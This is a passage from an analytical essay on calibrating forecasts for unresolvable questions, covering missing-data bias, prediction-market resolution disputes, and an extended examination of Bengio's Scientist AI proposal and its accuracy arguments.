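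Lost records can be almost as harmless, as when a flood in the harbour archive ruins the logbooks of inspected and uninspected ferries alike. But if a ferry's operator burned its logbook, that was probably because it showed something embarrassing. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, recommend distinguishing between such reasons when patients' outcomes are missing. Patients who moved away might plausibly have done as well as those who stayed, whereas patients who left because they got worse should count as failures.

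The question about Venice will resolve too late for anyone now relying on the forecast. Its date is part of the question, and nobody chose it by looking at the answer. But its horizon doesn't overlap with those of scored forecasts, because nobody has ever scored a forecast made almost three centuries ahead. We would have to extrapolate from shorter horizons, and on Kalshi the relationship between sports prices and outcomes changed even between a week and more than a month ahead.

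Questions with a deadline are worse than questions about a fixed date. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen before 2040, the answer to 40 of them will be yes, and 10 of those events have already happened. Every question resolved so far is a yes, but only 30 of the remaining 90 will be. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark and 10% in another could be inferred from the fact that the questions had resolved in time. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of scoring.

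The natural comparison for the counterfactual is with counties that did close their schools. Officials tend to close schools when infections are rising, so those counties may have had more deaths than this one would have had. For a fair comparison, X would need to include whatever the officials knew, and some counties in the same situation must have closed their schools. If a lottery had decided which schools closed, the comparison would be fair, as in a randomised trial. The forecaster must also treat "would have died" in the same way as "died", and its record on questions worded with "died" doesn't show that it does.

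Mental states are probably the hardest of the six for the independence condition. A signed resignation letter dated that morning would prove that the minister had decided, but hardly anything could prove the opposite, so questions resolved by documents are more likely to have yes answers. Questions resolved by voluntary disclosure may be more likely to have no answers, because a minister who told the truth on television has less to hide. We therefore can't be sure which way the bias runs. This problem is clearer in trials of methods to stop smoking. Researchers commonly assume that everyone who drops out is still smoking, though Higgins and colleagues doubt that everyone who quits reports it.

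The suit question was a real market on Polymarket, with over $200 million in trades. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe how the Ukrainian president wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The market settled on "no" after a vote, which drew much protest. If he had worn only military fatigues until July, or a matching suit and tie, the vague wording would hardly have mattered. Whether the question had a clear answer therefore depended on what he wore.

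This may be common. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and the best model told them apart only 57% of the time. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation. If so, recording a question's wording in X isn't enough to make R independent of Y.

### "True" and "resolved yes"

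So far Y has been the true answer, but in a track record Y is the ruling on each question. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody disputes it. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of a digital token. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. This suggests that rulings usually match what traders believe happened, although an undisputed ruling can still be wrong. Sometimes no available ruling is right. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of a 2024 chess championship in which two players were declared winners, but the market could resolve in favour of only one.

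Let Y* be 1 if a question resolves yes. If the resolver rules "no" on a share m of true claims and "yes" on a share a of false ones, then among questions with features x the share that resolves yes is

η*(x) = (1 − m) η(x) + a (1 − η(x)).

Suppose ministers had read the report in 60% of cases, and the resolver rules "no" unless a document proves they had. If a quarter of the true claims have no document, then η* = 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. A forecaster that gives 45% is perfectly calibrated to the rulings but 15 points below the rate at which ministers had read the report. On Q nobody makes a ruling, so the forecast can only be compared with the truth. Even if R is independent of Y, 45% is wrong there because it is a forecast of the resolver's ruling.

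Automated resolvers have their own conventions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the expert checked those 100 resolutions and found two with the wrong answer and two that should have had no answer. The system relied mainly on agents that tended to accept search snippets at face value. On their own, these agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. A forecaster trained on such resolutions could learn to predict what a search snippet will suggest.

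Wen and colleagues found that the best of five language models agreed with the final ruling in 90% of 259 disputed markets. This shows that a model can largely reproduce how the voters decide, but not that the voters were right.

Keeping only the clearest rulings makes the recorded answers more reliable but the selection of questions worse. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three language models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The models were unanimous and confident on 47% of the questions, and on those they matched Kalshi's ruling 97.9% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 83.4%, which implies about 71% on the rest. A benchmark that kept only the 47% would have cleaner answers, but R would then depend on how clear the evidence was, and that clarity may depend on the outcome.

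We could instead keep the same outcome on Q by asking how Kalshi would have ruled. But that asks what Kalshi's staff would have decided, and someone asking what a minister knew usually wants to know what the minister actually knew. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish the fact that someone claimed x from x itself.

If no fact settles a question, then Y has no value and calibration is undefined. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of yes to each of 100 questions, and the answer is yes for 63, no for 27, and undefined for 10 because they are too vague. Of the 90 questions with answers, 70% are yes. If we include the other 10, the share can be anything from 63% to 73%, depending on how we count them. More data won't settle the vague questions, but more precise wording might. For example, we could ask whether Zelenskyy will wear a matching jacket and trousers instead of whether he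 will wear a suit.

### How checkable facts differ from the rest

The best argument for an unchanged link is that what makes a claim true often has nothing to do with whether anyone checks it later. Ministers form their reading habits long before a leak. If a clerk happens to copy one set of diaries before a flood and not another, we have no reason to expect the uncopied ones to describe a different kind of minister. Much of what we believe about the unrecorded past depends on this kind of reasoning, and it would be odd to reject it all because the answers are missing.

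Events are more likely to leave a record than non-events. Paleka and colleagues note that news reports favour things that happened, so questions written from the news inherit that bias. In one benchmark built this way, even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to answer over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly. The bias can also go the other way. For example, journalists write less about a company after it closes, so a benchmark built from news is unlikely to ask about its later revenue, which is zero.

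Expecting a check can also change the answer. A minister who expects an inquiry may read the report more carefully, and a farmer who expects an audit may measure the land again. R then affects Y directly, even if whoever decides what to check knows nothing about the answers.

The independence condition is therefore most plausible when an indiscriminate, unpredictable event, such as a flood or a lottery, determines what gets checked. It is least plausible when someone with a stake in the answer controls the evidence, as is the case for many of the hidden facts that people most want to know about.

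### Correcting for dependence on the answer

If we know how strongly resolvability depends on the answer, we can correct for it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a yes among unresolvable questions with features x are

Pr(Y=1 | R=0) / Pr(Y=0 | R=0) = [Pr(Y=1) / Pr(Y=0)] × [Pr(R=0 | Y=1) / Pr(R=0 | Y=0)],

where every probability is also conditional on X = x. The same formula holds for resolvable questions with R=1 in place of R=0. Dividing one by the other removes the first bracket and leaves

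odds of η_Q(x) = λ(x) × odds of η_P(x),

where λ(x) is the odds that a true claim is unresolvable divided by the odds that a false one is.

A forecast of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. If the odds of being unresolvable are half as high for true claims as for false ones, λ is 1/2, the odds on Q are 2 to 1 and the right probability is 0.67. If they are twice as high, λ is 2, the odds on Q are 8 to 1 and the right probability is 0.89. Doubling or halving the odds never moves a probability by more than about 17 percentage points, but it can still matter for small risks, since it turns a 1% chance into about 2% or 0.5%.

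Medical statisticians call λ the informative missingness odds ratio. Spineli, Kalyvas and Pateras (2019), in *Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions*, define it both as the ratio of the odds of the event between missing and observed patients and as the ratio of the odds of going missing between patients with and without the event. The two ratios are equal within a single group of patients, and a value of 1 means the outcomes are missing at random.

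In their analyses, Spineli and colleagues describe their uncertainty about the logarithm of λ with a bell curve that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts λ between about 0.14 and 7.1 with 95% probability, a range that would move a forecast of 0.80 to anywhere from 0.36 to 0.97. They also cite a recommendation allowing a standard deviation as low as 0.5, which narrows the forecast's range to between 0.60 and 0.91. We have no reason to think unresolvable questions behave like missing patients, but these figures show how much uncertainty specialists in missing data consider reasonable when they know little about why data are missing.

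If resolvability depends only on the answer, λ is the same for every x. This is label shift, and the correction is the same one used to adjust the flu forecasts for a new base rate.

### Why resolved questions can't test the assumption

Suppose 1,100 questions have the same features. Of these, 400 resolved yes, 100 resolved no and 600 are unresolvable. The table shows three possible worlds.

| λ | True claims among the 600 | Share of true claims that resolve | Share of false claims that resolve |
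|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 400 (67%) | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 480 (80%) | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 533 (89%) | 43% | 60% |

In each of these worlds we would see 400 yes answers, 100 no answers and 600 blanks. A forecaster that gives 0.80 would be perfectly calibrated on the resolved questions, but it would be right about the unresolvable ones only when λ is 1.

Molenberghs and colleagues prove a general version of this, which also covers data where each person has several outcomes and some are missing. They take any fitted model in which missingness depends on the missing values, and keep what it implies about the observed data and about which values are missing. They then replace its predictions for the missing values, given the observed ones, with those that would hold if the data were missing at random. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well, because the replaced predictions don't affect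 the fit.

Molenberghs and colleagues explain that published tests of whether data are missing at random work only by assuming a particular form for the alternative model, which the observed data can't fully verify. For example, someone might assume that all patients' outcomes together follow a bell curve, and take a lopsided curve among the observed outcomes as a sign that low values are missing, when the full set of outcomes might be lopsided too.

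If few answers are missing, we can still limit the possible share of yes answers in the whole pool. In Le's data, 94.1% of Kalshi's closed political markets resolved, and 40.2% of those resolved yes. The overall share of yes answers would be 37.8% if the remaining 5.9% were all no, and 43.7% if they were all yes, so the missing answers can't change the overall base rate much. But the share of yes answers among the missing 5.9%, which are the questions in Q, could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

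### What would count as indirect evidence?

The most direct test is to pay for answers to a random sample of questions that would normally go unchecked. If forecasts of 80% come true 80% of the time in that sample too, we have good evidence for the rest of the group. This only works if cost is the reason the questions go unchecked. For other questions, a substitute might be to record forecasts about the contents of an archive that opens after a fixed number of years, then score them when it opens. This requires that nobody remove embarrassing files first.

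Another clue is how hard each answer was to get. *SMS-based smoking cessation intervention among university students* describes a plan to record how many emails, texts and phone calls each student needed before replying, and to check whether slow repliers were less likely to have quit smoking. We could do the same with forecasts. Suppose that among questions given 80%, 82% of those settled within a week came true, compared with 76% of those that took a year and 65% of those that took a lawsuit. That would suggest a share below 65% for questions that never resolve, though this is an extrapolation, since questions that nobody can settle may differ from those that merely took a long time.

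We can also compare places where different shares of questions resolve. Suppose one region has a strong freedom-of-information law and another has none. If resolved questions of the same kind come true 45% of the time in the first region and 60% in the second, the easily available answers may be disproportionately yes. But the regions' ministers may also differ, which could explain the gap. Higgins and colleagues similarly warn about comparing clinical trials with different amounts of missing data, because trials that lose more patients may differ in other ways.

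None of this gives a precise value for λ. According to *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, a parameter like this "cannot be informed by the data", and researchers should ideally ask experts for likely values. Experts can also give a separate value for each reason a question is unresolvable. Suppose the forecast is 80%, and a flood destroyed the records for half the unresolvable questions (λ = 1) while officials are withholding the records for the other half (λ = 1/4). The right probabilities are then 80% and 50%, or 65% on average.

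If experts can't agree on a value for λ, it may be enough to ask how extreme λ would have to be to change a decision. Someone who will act on any probability above 50% can rely on a forecast of 80% unless λ is 1/4 or less, provided that the forecast is right on P. The experts then need to judge whether false claims could plausibly have at least four times the odds of being unresolvable that true ones have. This is almost certainly implausible if the claims can't be resolved because an archive flooded, but it could well be plausible if they concern a minister's private intentions.

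## How does the Scientist AI proposal extend trust to unobservable statements?

The proposed Scientist AI would work out which explanations best fit everything on record and use them to estimate the probability of statements nobody can check. Its main proponent is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. Bengio and others described the idea in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a more formal argument that the system's probabilities would be accurate, and a separate argument about safety.

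The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true in that context. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, which gives a weight to every causal model under consideration, each of which is a program that specifies what causes what. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gives to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The posterior probability of a statement is the average of the models' probabilities for it, using the new weights. Nobody can calculate this exactly for models of the whole world, so the Predictor would learn to approximate it.

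### Claims as evidence

Most text consists of things people said, some of them false. Bengio and colleagues want to convert it into records that are all true before training on it. A factual observation records a measured value, a proven theorem or the output of a program. Everything else is recorded by default as a communication act, which says that a named source said something, and when and where. One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that the FAQ stated this in 2025 is true, even though the claim is false.

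The proposal treats the truth of the claim itself as a latent variable, something the data don't directly reveal. Whenever the Predictor has to account for a claim during training, it must also give a probability that the claim is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might explain why the source made the claim, and the Predictor gives probabilities for those too. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that such a system wouldn't conclude that the Earth is flat just because many people said so. Given everything else we know about the planet, a better explanation is that these people belong to a group with false beliefs.

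Here is an invented example of a claim serving as evidence. Suppose 60% of ministers had read a certain kind of report. Spokespeople say that the minister read it in 90% of the cases where this is true and 30% of the cases where it is false. After such a statement, the probability that the minister had read the report is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82.

The 30% figure can only be estimated from cases where the truth came out. Spokespeople may lie more freely when they expect no leak. If they make the claim for 90% of the ministers who hadn't read the report, the statement is no evidence, and the right probability is still 60%. So treating claims as evidence still requires an unchanged link. Sources must be as reliable about hidden facts as about checkable ones, or the Predictor must account for how much less reliable they are.

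*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment on how language models extend trust in this way. The models see the track records of fictional informants, and the experiment compares how much a record counts towards natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. If the record counts for less with spiritual explanations, the study doesn't treat this as an error, because the causes have no truth value within the task. By contrast, real claims about hidden causes may well be true or false, but they are hard to score because nobody knows which.

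### The argument for accuracy

Write x for a whole query, including both the statement and its context. Let f(x) be the Predictor's probability and b(x) the posterior's. (Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor Q, but here Q is the target population.)

The Scientist AI proposal requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only when f(x) = b(x) for every query. It then assumes that training brings f close to b: as training continues, f and b differ by more than a margin δ on a smaller and smaller share of the queries that people will actually ask, and δ itself shrinks to zero.

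If so, the Predictor's probability will rarely be high when the posterior probability isn't. For example, the share of queries where the Predictor's probability is above 95% and the posterior is below 90% must go to zero, because the two differ by more than 5 percentage points on every such query.

The strongest result concerns statements that follow from the data, such as the answer to a calculation. The posterior gives these a probability of 0 or 1. The Predictor counts as answering "true" when its probability is close to 1, "false" when close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data and computation, its answers to such questions approach those of a posterior with unlimited data. In a talk the year before, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said the worst outcome would be a system that fails to tell us some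 of what it could deduce.

But Bengio and colleagues point out that most statements don't follow from the data. They count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best we can generally do is infer their probability. So they ask for the posterior probability of such a statement instead of whether it is true. The data don't determine whether a minister intended to resign, but the data and the prior together determine the posterior probability that the minister did, just as a list of exam marks determines its average. "This posterior probability is between 60% and 70%" is therefore true or false as a matter of calculation.

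Suppose the Predictor's probability f is always within 2 percentage points of the posterior b. If the Predictor gives 65%, the posterior is between 63% and 67%, so the statement about the interval is true. If the Predictor gives 69%, the posterior could be 71%, so the statement might be false. In practice someone would need to know this margin, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

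The interval only bounds the posterior probability. A posterior of 65% would still lie between 60% and 70% even if only 40% of the ministers with that posterior really intended to resign.

### Does it survive a change in the mix of questions?

Matching the posterior at every query is a conditional property, so it still holds when the mix of queries changes, for the same reason that conditional calibration does.

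The convergence assumption is about shares of queries, so the mix of queries does matter for it. As in the 98/2 example, large errors on a few training queries could become common if people ask those queries more often in deployment. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by assuming convergence on the deployment queries, which good performance on the training queries wouldn't establish.

Unlimited training that drove the objective to its minimum would remove the problem, because f would approach b at every query and therefore under any fixed mix of queries. But any real Predictor will have had finite training, and Bengio and colleagues accept that it may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when new experiments probe untested conditions.

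### Close to the posterior or right about the world?

Take any group of queries, such as all those about ministers' intentions that receive a forecast near 65%. The Predictor's error on the group has two parts:

average f − share true = (average f − average b) + (average b − share true).

The convergence argument is about the gap between f and b, which more computation can reduce. The gap between b and the share of statements that are true is the posterior's own miscalibration, and a perfect Predictor would reproduce it exactly. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are insufficient or the class of models is wrong.

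Two of the Scientist AI proposal's requirements are meant to make the posterior accurate. At least one of the causal models under consideration must be correct, which the proposal describes as plausible because programs can express every known scientific theory. The data must also, in the limit, reveal as much about the causal model as all observable facts together would. Even then, the data can't settle anything the observable facts don't determine. If two models make the same predictions about everything observable but differ on something hidden, every new record multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their relative weights never change.

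In the earlier group of 1,100 questions, two models fit the answers and the blanks equally well, one with λ = 2 and one with λ = 1/2, where λ measures how resolvability depends on the answer. But the first model implies that 89% of the 600 hidden claims are true, and the second implies that 67% are.

| Prior weight on the first model | Posterior probability for a hidden claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
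| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 87% |

With equal weights, the posterior is 11 points too low if the first model is right and 11 points too high if the second is. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, says the system is meant to average over two theories when they fit all past observations equally well. I think averaging is better than picking one. The posterior is also right on average over the worlds in the prior, much as Dawid's coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, but it is still 11 points off in the one world we live in.

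The framework does have an advantage over a simple track record. Bengio and colleagues include in the data which statements were observed, so the posterior can account for how each record came to exist, which a forecaster trained only to match resolved answers can't do. For instance, memoirs that describe how officials decide what to release can add weight to a model in which leaks favour true claims, and the posterior for hidden claims will then fall.

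The proposal also requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, on the grounds that causal laws don't change over time. This is a weaker assumption than an unchanged link. In the earlier example, briefing packs affected ministers in the same way everywhere, but the link still changed because the packs were less common in the unresolvable cases. Someone who knew the mechanism perfectly would still have to work out how common the packs were in those cases.

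The requirement also compares the past with the future, not what people have observed with what they haven't. For example, a future minister's intention to resign might share its mechanism only with past ministers' intentions, which nobody observed either.

### Truth or what people would say?

So far I have assumed that the Predictor answers "Is x true?" with the probability that x is true, but it might instead learn to give the probability that well-informed people would say x. These probabilities are nearly the same for checked claims, because people usually accept a proof or a measurement once they know about it, but they can differ for unchecked ones. Suppose well-informed people would say that a minister had read the report in 90% of hidden cases, when it is true in only 50%. A Predictor that had learned what people would say would give 90% on average in these cases, and its record on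 checked claims could be as good as that of a Predictor that gave 50%.

This is part of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The problem is how to get a system to report what it has worked out internally when nobody can supply the right answers for training.

Limited overlap between statements with known answers and those without makes the problem worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that for topics such as psychology, history and what people want, the only data are usually things people have said. Statements with known answers are mostly theorems, measurements and program outputs, so a good record on them may be weak evidence of reliability on statements about people's minds.

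Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor will get practice in every field, because it must give a probability that each claim it accounts for is true. They also expect facts to explain more than claims do. If a chemical compound has some property, that fact can explain what many people say about it in different contexts. Facts also have to be consistent with each other, even when people's claims are not. A causal model that includes the facts should therefore predict the data better and gain weight in the posterior.

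The Scientist AI proposal calls another part of the reply semantic anchoring. The same words name a possible fact and the content of a claim about it, so the simplest way to learn is to use one meaning for both. A Predictor that gave "x is true" a different meaning would need a more complicated model, and that meaning would have to fit the paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences of x. The proposal presents these arguments as premises that experiments need to validate, not as proven results.

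The reply seems convincing when several kinds of evidence bear on the same statement. A flat Earth would conflict with satellite orbits and time zones, which no theory about who says what could explain. I am less convinced about the minister. If fifty newspapers repeat a spokesperson's statement, the fact that the spokesperson made it explains all fifty articles, whether or not it was true. "Officials would say x" might then explain the data about as well as "x is true", and it would pass most tests of paraphrase and translation.

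*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. A correlation might reflect a cause, a common cause or how someone selected the data, so a system that only observes can't work out the correct causal model without causal assumptions. It also argues that mapping language onto reality may be impossible. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes.

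Bengio and colleagues restrict their causal models to ones that respect the order of events, and their data can include experiments that other people ran. That answers much of the objection where someone has run a relevant experiment. It doesn't help much with the earlier question about school closures if only counties with rising infections closed their schools, and the answer would again depend heavily on the prior.

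### Tests so far

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests for a working system:

- Inspect the Explainer's hypotheses, and check whether the Predictor's answers about a claim fit with its answers about who would make that claim.
- Check that paraphrases and translations of a statement get the same probability, and that the probabilities respect contradiction and logical consequence.
- Ask for the truth of kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as claims.

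The last of these bears most directly on unobservable statements. Researchers could withhold every factual observation in one field, say chemistry, train only on what chemists wrote, and then compare the Predictor's probabilities with the withheld facts. This would be a demanding test, since Le's method of correcting market prices did poorly when Le left out a whole domain. Even a good result would come from a field where people can check the answers.

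Asked at the 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift, and suggested checking it against an ordinary language model's understanding. This check would catch a Predictor that used words strangely. It would be less useful for detecting one that had learned what people would say, because ordinary language models also learn from what people say.

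LawZero has not yet published results from such tests on a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper is theoretical and lists the empirical work as a future task. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a formal case that rests on assumptions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said LawZero still needed to show on a small scale that its method makes models more honest without making them less capable. LawZero could do this by fine-tuning an existing language model, but the mathematical guarantees would then no longer apply.

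Experiments on ordinary language models give some reason to doubt that labels are enough to separate claims from facts. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on documents containing invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Notices before and after each document stated emphatically that it was untrue. When Penman asked about the claims, the model identified them as fictional only about 9% of the time, no better than without the notices. Models do interpret such notices correctly when they appear in a prompt.

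Penman then trained a separate module to adjust how the model's weights changed as it learned from the documents. With this module and no notices, the model identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time. So a model can learn the distinction if the training procedure enforces it. The Scientist AI's training would also differ from ordinary fine-tuning, because the Predictor would have to give a separate probability that each claim is true. Penman also cites evidence that language models already give more weight to information from sources that appear reliable.

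Researchers have also begun to test whether language models' probabilities are consistent with each other. The Predictor could answer a question directly or average over the Explainer's hypotheses, and both methods should give the same result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an aide put a report in the minister's briefing pack. If the aide did, there is a 90% chance that the minister read it, and if not, a 40% chance. When asked directly for the probability that the minister read the report, the Predictor should then answer 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading models satisfy this rule without special training. It cites earlier findings that language models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

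A model that breaks these rules must be wrong about something, but a model can follow them and still be wrong. For example, both methods would still give 65% if the model were mistaken about how common the packs were.
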